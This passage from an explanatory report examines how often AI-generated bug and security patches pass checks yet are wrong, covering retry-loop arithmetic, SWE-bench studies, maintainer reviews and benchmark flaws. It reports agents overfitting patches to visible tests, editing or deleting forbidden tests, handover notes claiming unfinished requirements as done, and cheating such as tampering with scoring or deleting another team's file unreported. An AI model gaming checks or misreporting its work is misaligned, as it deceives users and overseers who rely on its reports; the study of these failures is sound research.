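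The search spaces contained no correct patch for 45 of the bugs, one for most of the others, and never more than four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were far more common. The tools typically found hundreds of passing patches per bug, and sometimes about a thousand. For PHP, they found only tens per bug. PHP's test suite had 8,471 tests, while no other program in the benchmark had more than 773. For three of the PHP bugs, every patch that passed was correct.

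Allowing a repair tool to make more kinds of edits can make it more likely to accept a wrong patch. In one setting, Prophet's search space contained correct patches for 13 PHP bugs, and for ten of them the first patch to pass was correct. Long and Rinard then let Prophet write more elaborate conditions, such as "less than" comparisons. The search space still contained all the correct patches, but the first patch to pass was now correct for only seven bugs. For the other six, a tool that stops at the first passing patch would have accepted a wrong one.

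Information from outside the tests helped identify correct patches. Prophet learned from human developers' patches which edits tend to be right, and tried the most likely ones first. SPR searched the same edits using handwritten rules. In their standard settings, each could generate a correct patch for 19 bugs. Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 of them, and SPR's for 11.

### Language models and visible tests

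A language model has far more outside information than Prophet had, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human code and can read the bug report. Its first patch is usually an attempt at the real problem, so the second premise looks safer than it did for GenProg. But when a loop sends a failing test back to the model for another try, it also gives the model the narrower goal of passing that test.

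*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) tested this on 449 bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. One tool wrote a patch for each, and another wrote a visible test from the same description. The test had to fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. The projects' own tests stayed hidden until the end.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, 229 of the first patches passed their visible tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, 176 passed the visible tests and 58 of those (33.0%) failed the hidden ones. Separate tools wrote the patches and the visible tests, so these figures mostly reflect how much the visible tests missed.

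The remaining 220 Claude tasks went into a repair loop. The model was given the test, the error output and the relevant code, and could change the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The visible test then passed in 22 cases, usually because the model had changed the patch. Of these repairs, 14 failed the hidden tests (another table in the paper gives 15). This raised Claude's overall overfitting rate from 21.8% to 25.5%, and GPT-4o's rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. After subtracting tasks that were already right and others that the loop broke, the net gain with Claude was only four tasks.

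In one case, a bug report described a Python astronomy library mixing up single and double quotation marks. The refined patch called a text-replacement function three times in a row just to make the visible test pass.

Keeping whichever try happens to pass a test is enough to cause overfitting, even if the model never reads the test. When the researchers hid the test and the extra information, so that Claude knew only that its patch hadn't passed, eight of the 14 repairs that passed the test still failed the hidden tests. The tasks that reached the loop were also probably harder than average, because the first attempt at them had failed. With only 22 repairs, the study can't tell whether repairs failed the hidden tests because the model had seen the test, because the loop kept whichever try passed, or because the tasks were harder.

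The quality of the check mattered a great deal. When Ahmed and Shinnar let Claude see the developers' own tests for the bug, only 13 of 223 passing patches (5.8%) failed the remaining hidden tests. The rate was low partly because those hidden tests covered only behaviour that had worked before, which made them easier to pass. Much stronger models have since replaced the two in the study, so its percentages are better evidence of how overfitting arises than of how common it is now.

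*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) gives a newer example, which it classes as "test-specific heuristic overfitting". Claude's patch for a Java program avoided the one function call that had failed, and it passed every test the developers had written. But it didn't copy the program's data the way they intended.

Telling a model to ignore the tests doesn't seem to help much. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) compared models that wrote code with and without the tests in their prompts. Out of 854 tests, models with the tests in their prompts passed between 213 and 230 that they had failed without them. When the prompt also told them not to use the tests, the gain was almost the same, between 211 and 227. Some of that gain may be legitimate, because a test can clarify a vague requirement. But a developer can't rely on an instruction to keep the second premise true.

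### What retrying does

Even if a model never tailors its repairs to the check, the loop still searches for a repair that passes, because it discards the tries that fail and keeps the first that passes. To calculate the effect for a given task, let *c* be the chance that a try is correct and *w* the chance that it is wrong but passes. Assume for now that correct repairs always pass and that the tries are independent. The chance that a try visibly fails is then 1 − *c* − *w*.

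The first try produces a silent error with chance *w*. The loop makes a second try only if the first one visibly fails, so the chance of a silent error on the second try is (1 − *c* − *w*) × *w*. Each further try multiplies this by another (1 − *c* − *w*). Adding up the chances for at most *n* tries gives:

```text
silent errors = w/(c + w) × (1 − (1 − c − w)^n)
```

The first factor is the share of passing repairs that are wrong, which doesn't depend on *n*. The second is the chance that at least one try passes. The table shows the results for an ordinary task and a hard one, both with a *w* of 0.08.

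| Task | Most tries allowed | Right | Silently wrong | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*c* = 0.20) | 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| | 2 | 34% | 14% | 52% |
| | 5 | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| | No limit | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Hard (*c* = 0.02) | 1 | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| | 2 | 4% | 15% | 81% |
| | 5 | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| | No limit | 20% | 80% | 0% |

On the ordinary task, five tries nearly triple both the chance of a right answer and the chance of a silent error. On the hard task, most of the visible failures that retrying removes become silent errors. In both cases, an agent would pass its own check more often.

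A correct repair may be impossible. In the invoice example, suppose the agent has no way to find the 40 missing due dates, so *c* is 0, and the check still requires only a run without errors. If the agent has an 8% chance on each try of guessing the dates or quietly leaving out late customers, five tries end in a silent error 34% of the time, and a loop with no limit on tries is certain to end in one.

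Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in practice. They had models write short Python programs repeatedly until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on it. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, they were wrong so often that even unlimited tries couldn't match the accuracy of a single try by GPT-4o.

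Chen and colleagues' results appear to point the other way because the two studies divide by different totals. When models wrote whole programs, the strongest model in the study, GPT-5.6-luna, made few mistakes, but the check on typical inputs accepted 71.3% of its wrong programs that ran cleanly. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the figure was 51.7%. Suppose a strong model has *c* = 0.90 and *w* = 0.06. Then 60% of its wrong tries pass, but only about 6% of its passing repairs are wrong. For the ordinary task in the table, only 10% of wrong tries pass, but 29% of passing repairs are wrong. The share of passing repairs that are wrong matters more to a user who receives one, and by that measure the strong model is much safer.

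How many tries to allow depends on how much harm a silent error does. Suppose it does as much harm as a correct repair does good, and a visible failure does no harm. Then each try at the ordinary task helps on average, and each try at the hard one does harm. A developer usually can't tell the two kinds of task apart in advance. Ordinary tasks drop out sooner, so later tries go increasingly to hard ones. If half the tasks are of each kind at the start, about 42% of the repairs that pass on the first try are wrong, compared with 53% of those that pass on the fifth, and it's best to stop after four tries.

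Stroebl and colleagues found limits of this size when they ran up to 200 tries per task with several possible penalties for a wrong program that passed the check. Even when computing time was free, the best number of tries was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a right one, the best number for some weak models was zero.

### When tries affect each other

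In a real repair loop, the tries are rarely independent, because the model sees its last attempt and the resulting error. If it makes the same mistake each time, five tries give the same 20%, 8% and 72% as one.

Feedback can also change *c* and *w* from one try to the next. A good error message raises *c*, as when a booking tool reports that a flight's date is in the past. Feedback that reveals only what the check requires may raise *w* instead. The invented figures below illustrate how much this matters over five tries at the ordinary task.

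| What feedback does | Right | Silently wrong | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent tries) | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| Raises *c* by 0.05 each try | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Raises *w* by 0.04 each try | 54% | 35% | 11% |

In the last row, the loop produces fewer visible failures than independent tries would, but also fewer right answers. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would think the feedback was helping.

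Ahmed and Shinnar's results are far from what independent tries would produce. With Claude, 51% of the first patches passed their visible tests. If later tries had been independent and every task equally hard, about half of the remaining 220 would have passed on the second try and nearly all within 15, but only 22 ever passed. This is probably partly because some visible tests were wrong. Among the patches that passed the visible tests, the share that failed the hidden tests rose from 22% on the first try to 64% in the loop. That rise could come from harder tasks, from patches increasingly fitted to the visible tests, or from both.

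Taking a vote among several repairs works only if the repairs make different mistakes. Smith and colleagues ran GenProg 20 times on each faulty student program, with different random choices each time, and combined the resulting patches by taking the most common answer. The combined programs did no better on the hidden tests than single patches, because the patches were too similar.

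## How often passing bug fixes are wrong

Measuring how often passing bug fixes are wrong requires a stricter standard than the check they passed. Researchers have used the rest of the project's tests, the developers' own fix, and the judgment of the project's maintainers. The share of passing fixes they found to be wrong ranges from a few percent to more than half, mostly because the studies count different things.

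### Three tools on SWE-bench Verified

Wang, Pradel and Liu, who found the faulty SymPy patch, studied the patches that three 2024 tools (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) submitted for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 877 passed the benchmark's tests. The tools couldn't see those tests while they worked, so they couldn't tailor patches to them. A wrong patch could pass only because the tests covered too little.

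The benchmark judges a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. The researchers first ran every existing test file in each project, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' fix passed. They left out failures that concerned only code layout and reran the tests 20 times to exclude any that fail at random.

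One of the 68 was a CodeStory patch for Django, a web framework. It changed how Django encodes user session data, but the existing decoding function couldn't read the result. Django already had a test that catches this mistake, but the benchmark didn't run it.

Next, the researchers looked for wrong patches that the developers' tests would miss. They used differential testing, the method that had exposed the SymPy patch and that can also serve as a safeguard. A language model tries to write a test that gives different results for the two patches. It succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

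Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly incorrect and four certainly correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the bug reports didn't specify the behaviour on which the two patches differed. In one of these cases, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure, because the figure's canvas can't be saved. CodeStory's patch saves and loads the figure without its canvas, while the developers' patch makes the canvas available again after loading. The person who reported the bug asked only for the crash to stop, and both patches stop it.

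The 22 incorrect patches went wrong in several ways:

| Problem | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke something that had worked | 11 | The SymPy patch that lets imaginary coordinates through |
| Fixed only part of the bug | 6 | A scikit-learn setting that should accept any fraction still causes an error for some |
| Added an unnecessary change | 3 | A Django patch fixes the bug but also repeats a line, so a list contains duplicates |
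| Contained a plain coding error | 2 | A SymPy patch tries to catch a type of error that the program never defined |

The scikit-learn patch is only incomplete. The 14 patches in the first and third rows are more worrying because the tool changed behaviour that nobody had asked it to change.

Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the developers' fix because of an extra change and only four because of a missing change. Most of the rest made the same change in a different way.

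### How 28.6% becomes 11.0%

It is tempting to multiply the two rates. If 29.6% of passing patches behave differently and 28.6% of those are wrong, then about 8.5% of passing patches are wrong. But this leaves out some patches that the researchers already knew to be wrong. Of the 68 patches that failed the full set of developers' tests, 45 were among the 260 with different behaviour. For the other 23, the language model had not found a test that told the two patches apart. The estimate has to add them back:

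```text
wrong among the 260:        260 × 22/77  ≈  74
wrong but not among them:                   23
total:                                   ≈  97 of 877, about 11%
```

The paper reports that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong. Counting them as failures would have lowered the three tools' average success rate by about 6 points from the benchmark's reported 58%.

The 11% estimate is rough. The researchers calculate that a sample of 77 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which would put the overall figure between 8% and 14%. The estimate also counts all 51 undecided patches as correct. If all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. GPT-4o mini, the small, cheap language model that wrote the tests, may also have missed some differences. So 11% is better read as a low estimate for these three tools than as a midpoint.

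Half of the 22 incorrect patches passed every test the developers had written, so running all of a project's existing tests would not catch every incorrect patch.

### What maintainers would accept

Tests can't show whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, would want a patch. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had maintainers review 296 changes by five AI models. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) accepted each change or asked for more work, without being told whether a human or a model had written it.

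Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR had them review 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 points below their scores on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged its change on about 23%. The maintainers therefore rejected roughly six in ten of the changes that had passed, compared with about three in ten of the human-written ones.

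That is far more than 11%, but many of the rejected changes worked. METR asked the maintainers for the main reason behind each rejection:

- "Core functionality" means that the change doesn't resolve the issue or has bugs.
- "Breaks other code" means that it damages something unrelated.
- "Code quality" means that the code is long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Code quality matters to maintainers, but it has little to do with whether a program does what somebody intended. The 24-point gap includes rejections over code quality, so the gap due to faulty behaviour alone must be smaller.

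The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers found core functional faults in more of its passing changes. With Claude 4 Opus, many tasks moved from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality. A higher test score can therefore come with more or fewer hidden faults, depending on the model.

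METR also asked how close each change was to being mergeable, and tried counting anything more than 80% of the way there as a pass. About 85% of the human changes met that threshold. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores, so fussiness about the last details doesn't seem to explain the gap.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review. For this reason, METR says it hasn't found a limit on what the models can do. The comparison was lenient in other ways, because the maintainers ignored missing tests and couldn't run the project's own tests to look for bugs. The panel was also very small, with only four maintainers. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and some of that spread may reflect personal taste,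 since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each.

### Checks that reject good fixes

Tests can also reject a correct fix. METR looked for such cases on SWE-bench Verified by having maintainers review some failing patches from 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid fix in only one task.

The problem is much bigger in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

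OpenAI used an automatic filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks, then reviewed those in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the code and the models' past attempts investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so some of those may also be broken.

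Some of the broken tasks have overly strict tests, which check for details that the task description never mentions and so reject many working solutions. In others, the description leaves out a requirement or points the model towards the wrong behaviour. These faults make models look worse than they are. But some tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes, which inflates models' scores. The engineers judged such weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%.

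OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests, but it reported tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes too, and those inflate its models' scores. It also withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

An overly strict test wastes a repair loop's tries and also raises the share of accepted repairs that are wrong. In the retry calculation's ordinary task, that share was 29%. If the test also rejects half of the correct tries, the loop keeps trying and the share rises to 44%, even though the repairer is no worse and the test is no more likely to pass a bad try.

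### FrontierCode 2.0

The models that Wang, Pradel and Liu studied with their PatchDiff method are now well out of date, as are those in METR's review. Models from 2026 get many more tasks right, but they still produce some wrong patches that pass the tests. Wang, Huang and colleagues traced incorrect patches to false claims in the models' reasoning. They also examined sessions in which four open-weight models had passed the tests, and nearly all contained at least one false claim. Most of these claims did no harm, but some left defects that the tests missed.

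Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around METR's question of whether a project's maintainer would merge a model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a harder version from October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each.

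Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how the previous version graded patches, using hidden tests and a maintainer's list of criteria. The criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. In the new version, a solution scores zero if it fails any criterion marked "blocking". Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%.

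These averages include partial marks, and a solution can lose marks for its design, so Opus 5.5's 45.5% is neither the share of its changes that maintainers would merge nor the share that are correct.

Cognition's criteria for "thoroughness" are the most relevant to intent. They cover what a careful programmer would infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the model should fix both. A patch that fixes only the first does what the user literally asked and would pass a test based on the user's report.

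The human fixes had flaws too. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's reviews often found cases the original developers had missed, and in one project an AI agent found a security flaw in the merged code. This matters for any study that uses the developers' fix as its standard. For example, some of the 51 undecided patches in the PatchDiff study may be better than the fixes they differ from.

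### Work that agents report as finished

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests agents on 101 much larger assignments, each in a different real project. Each agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, played by a language model. It receives a short briefing, has to find out the detailed requirements from colleagues and records, and then writes the code. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code on average (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*), so the agents are building features more than fixing bugs.

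GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for the new behaviour but completed only eight of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed seven. Missing information was only part of the problem, because when GPT-6 Astra was given all the requirements at the start, it passed nearly 79% of the tests but still completed only eight assignments.

Completion rates are this low partly because one failed test is enough to fail an assignment. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements would meet all of them only 12% of the time. A single overly strict test would also be enough to fail an assignment.

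The agents' reports are more relevant to silent errors. At the end of each assignment, the agent writes a handover note. Opus 5.5's notes listed 826 requirements as finished, but 255 (31%) failed their tests. A colleague who relied on the notes would not have known to check those requirements. Cornelißen also reports that 94 assignments expressly forbade changes to existing tests, but agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of them.

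Other recent tests show the same gap between partial and complete success. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) cites results from the payments company Stripe, which had agents connect software to its payment system. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

*Take It From Here* (2026) has agents take over existing projects and deliver 37 requested changes. In the better of its two main set-ups, the code usually compiled and the regression tests usually passed, but the agents passed the tests for the requested change only 9% of the time. A repair loop that checked only compilation and regression tests would have accepted most of this work. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents build other agents to a user's requirements. Common failures included overfitting to the visible examples and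 claiming without support that the work was complete.

Current models can exceed a 10% completion rate on other benchmarks, though. Wong (2026), in *ORGWorld*, reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of 56 simulated workdays, which required completing every responsibility and taking no prohibited action. That benchmark covers office work rather than programming, and 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20% of the days.

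### How often agents cheat

None of these figures separates honest mistakes from gaming. The security company Gray Swan measures gaming directly in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which began in December 2026 and includes a test of 20 models on ordinary tasks. A model's cheating rate is the share of its runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The deletion would have passed a check that measured only free space.

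Cheating rates vary widely between models, so the choice of model matters for a developer worried about gaming. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

A model that rarely cheats can still produce incorrect work. Opus 5.5 rarely cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios, yet almost a third of the requirements it reported as finished in SWE-CoWork failed their tests. The two evaluations use different tasks, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the contrast fits Wang, Huang and colleagues' finding that most incorrect patches involve a false belief about the code or the task.

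The table lists what each main figure counts and what total it is a percentage of. Only the 7.8%, 29.6% and 11.0% figures are percentages of the same total.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 7.8% | Patches that fail the developers' full set of tests | 877 passing patches |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 29.6% | Patches that behave differently from the developers' fix | 877 passing patches |
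| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 28.6% | Patches that are certainly incorrect | 77 of the patches with different behaviour |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 11.0% | Estimated incorrect patches | 877 passing patches |
| METR | 24.2 points | Gap between test scores and adjusted acceptance by maintainers, including rejections for style | All attempts at 95 tasks, passing or not |
| OpenAI | About 30% | Broken tasks, whether too strict, too lax or unclear | 731 tasks |
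| Cognition | 45.5% | Opus 5.5's average score, with partial marks | All its attempts, with zero for any that fail a blocking criterion |
| Xuan | Under 8% | Assignments in which the best models passed every test | 101 assignments |
| Xuan | 31% | Requirements that failed their tests | 826 requirements that Opus 5.5 reported as finished |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% to 62.8% | Runs in which the agent cheated | All runs, averaged over 25 scenarios |

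## How often security fixes change what a program does

The usual check on a security fix is that a known attack no longer works. An attack normally goes through a feature, such as an image reader or a login form, so a patch can pass this check by removing the feature. GenProg did this when it fixed a web server's vulnerability by disabling POST requests.

Fixes for ordinary bugs are less likely than security fixes to remove functionality. If a program can't sort a list, a patch that removes sorting would fail the most obvious test. But a security fix is meant to stop an attack, and deleting the code that the attack exploits can do that.

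Researchers use a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers the flaw, to test whether a patch stops the attack. They often have only one, so a patch can also pass by blocking that input while others still trigger the flaw. Such an incomplete fix is dangerous, but legitimate users may notice no difference, whereas removing a feature affects them directly. Many studies count incomplete fixes and removed features together.

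### Passing the developers' tests

Le and colleagues, who described the PHP `range()` patches, collected 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, an agent received a description and instructions for building and testing the program, then wrote a patch.

Each patch then went through four checks. The patched program had to build and to survive ten runs of the proof of concept, because some flaws appear only on some runs. It also had to pass the project's regression tests, which check that earlier behaviour still works, and the developer's tests for the bug. The developers' fixes pass all four checks for every bug in the set.

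| Model | Stopped the attack | Passed regression tests | Passed developer's tests | Attack-stopping patches that failed the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7, the newest of the three models, stopped the attack in 101 cases, nearly the whole benchmark, but 33 of those patches failed the developer's tests. Among patches that stopped the attack, the share that failed the tests fell with the newest model, but each model tried each bug only once, so part of the drop could be chance.

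The regression tests barely separated good patches from bad. Sonnet 4.0's patches left more than a fifth of the attacks working but still passed these tests 97.3% of the time. A program with a security hole normally passes its own regression tests, so a patch that did nothing would pass too. A patch fails only if it breaks something the tests cover, and they often don't cover the inputs near a newly found flaw.

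Le and colleagues also showed the agent the proof of concept. For the 62 bugs in Go programs, this was a short, readable program that called the faulty function. With it, Sonnet 4.0 stopped 59 attacks instead of 43, but the number of its patches that also passed the developer's tests rose only from 26 to 30. The share of attack-stopping patches that failed those tests rose from about 40% to about 49%. For the C and C++ bugs, the proof of concept was usually a file of raw data, and showing it to the agent made no difference to either count.

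### One design among several

Some of the patches that failed a developer's test may only have followed a different design. Suppose a program crashes on a file that is shorter than its stated length. The developers might have the program read whatever data is there, while another competent programmer might have it refuse the file. If the developers' test checks for the partial contents, the patch that refuses the file fails, although many users would accept either behavior.

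Le and colleagues accept that some of their tests may be too narrow, but they don't estimate how many of the 33 failures were acceptable designs. CVE-Bench's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, which describes another benchmark for security patches, gives a rough idea of the scale. In May 2026 its author found that five security tests had rejected valid alternative fixes, and correcting the tests raised the models' scores by three to seven points. If Opus 4.7's score on the developer's tests rose by seven points, the share of its attack-stopping patches that failed those tests would drop from about a third to about a quarter.

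That is only an illustration, since the two benchmarks have different tests. There are also errors in the opposite direction, because some patches that pass a developer's test will be wrong on other inputs. These are old bugs with public fixes, so the right answers may have been in a model's training data.

### Six hard flaws

When a patch fails a developer's test, the failure doesn't show whether the patch left the flaw open or broke something else. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a password manager company, recorded the two outcomes separately in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

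They chose six serious flaws in widely used software, including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. All six became public between March and May 2026, too late for the fixes to be in the models' training data, and fixing each one required changes in several places. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 patches. In some runs the model had a single attempt, and in others it could try again after a validator's report or explore freely. The nine prompts for each flaw differed in how much they told the model and how much of it was true.

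The researchers dropped 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the other 6,080:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed unrelated behaviour.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

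Among the patches that fixed the vulnerability without introducing another, about 44% (20.1 out of 46.1) changed what the program did. Some altered how the program parsed expressions, and some rejected valid input along with malicious input. Others replaced a list of permitted items with a list of forbidden ones, which lets through anything the list's author didn't think of.

Even the patches in the first two groups were often fragile. More than a third of them blocked the route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could use input to make a component that evaluates expressions run commands. Both models often just neutralised certain characters in the input. The proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one that can't run such commands, whatever the input.

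### How far to trust the 44%

The flaws were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to simple ones. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler (2026) says many news reports left that out.

Some prompts deliberately gave a false account of the cause or the fix, and only 15% of the resulting patches were clean. This is realistic for a repair loop, since a repairer often works from somebody else's mistaken diagnosis. The false prompts lowered the average, but they don't explain most of the shortfall, because only 31% of patches were clean even when all the guidance was correct.

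Wheeler also summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits, which objected that some prompts forbade testing and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) that blocked the supplied exploit, but called this figure far too generous as a measure of repair. The 86% and the 26% are compatible, and the gap between them resembles the one Le and colleagues found between stopping the attack and passing the developer's tests. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

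The grading is a more serious weakness. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged two grades for each patch, one from a fresh session of the model that wrote it and one from the other model. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), quotes figures from the paper's later pages. The automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux case, 248 patches contained a small bug that was also in the maintainers' first fix, which the graders were using as their answer key. The graders caught the bug in 24 of those patches.

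That mistake makes the clean rate look too high. Nobody has shown which way the graders erred on changes to unrelated behaviour, the category behind the 44%. The Linux case also shows that human experts don't always write a clean fix on the first try, and the study has no human group for comparison.

1Password used the paper to launch a security research team, so it stood to benefit from a striking result. But it published all the patches and its software, so others can regrade the patches. The 44% is best read as a noisy estimate for difficult flaws under mixed instructions.

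### Crashes in the Linux kernel

Google tests the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, on generated inputs, as OSS-Fuzz does with other programs, and reports each crash with an input that reproduces it. Because the report is machine-written, it doesn't explain what the code is for, so a repairer that relies on it has little to aim for except stopping the crash.

In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the developers' fixes by hand with 31 GPT-4o patches that had stopped a crash. Ten patches appeared to do the same thing as the developers' fix. Seven changed the right functions but didn't address the cause. The other 14, which the researchers classed as wrong, had little or nothing in common with the real fix beyond preventing the crash. An earlier tool, CrashFixer, had a similar share of its patches classed as wrong (52%).

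The sample is small and the model is old. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, built a much larger benchmark of 534 recent kernel bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes, but only about 20% of its patches both stopped the crash and matched the developers' fix. A language model made this comparison, and it counted two patches as matching only if they had the same structure and logic, apart from variable names. Many good patches would fail that standard, so Huang and colleagues treat 20% as a lower limit on the share of bugs that Claude fixed properly, and 74% as an upper limit.

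That range is too wide to show how many of the patches were wrong. Huang and colleagues made a more informative comparison in the same study, running Gemini 3 Pro with and without a tool that compiles the patched kernel, runs the crashing input and reports the result.

| | Stopped the crash | Also matched the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| Without crash feedback | 58.1% | 15.0% |
| With crash feedback | 75.0% | 15.3% |

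Without feedback, about a quarter of the patches that stopped the crash matched the developers' fix. If the extra patches gained with feedback had matched as often, the matching rate would have risen by about four points, but it rose by only 0.3. The bugs that needed feedback may have been harder and had more possible fixes, which would make an exact match less likely. Even so, this result looks very much like the case in the retry calculation where feedback raises the chance of a wrong repair that passes. Huang and colleagues also attribute part of the gain to patches that merely suppress the crash.

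Telling the agent which files the developers had changed had the opposite effect. The agent stopped fewer crashes (69.4%) but matched the developers' fix more often (17.2%). Knowing where the fault was helped the agent repair it, while feedback on whether the program still crashed mostly helped it stop the crash.

Huang and colleagues describe three common ways a patch can stop a crash without properly fixing the bug. Some patches return early from a function, so the code never reaches the failing line. Others replace a bad value with a valid one when they should return an error, much as the invoice script might date an undated invoice to 1970. A third kind fixes the line that crashed but leaves related parts of the kernel in an inconsistent state. Any of these can change what a program running on the kernel receives, and the second gives the program a wrong answer instead of an error it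 could have handled.

### Software built around language models

Some programs now pass a language model's output straight to a database, a web page or another tool, so an attacker who can influence the model can attack the program through it. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 41 such flaws and tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model on them.

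One flaw was in LlamaIndex, a toolkit that lets a model write database queries in SQL. An attacker could use SQL's `ATTACH DATABASE` command to create files on the machine. The agent's patch refused any query that contained a dangerous keyword, including harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach". The developers instead used a database feature that inspects what a query is about to do, so they could block the action without refusing those harmless queries.

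Ma and colleagues tested patches against several versions of each attack and against normal use. Of 772 attempts, 201 passed all the tests. Another 120 blocked every version of the attack but broke normal use, so 37% of the 321 patches that blocked every version also broke something. A further 219 preserved normal use but left at least one version of the attack working.

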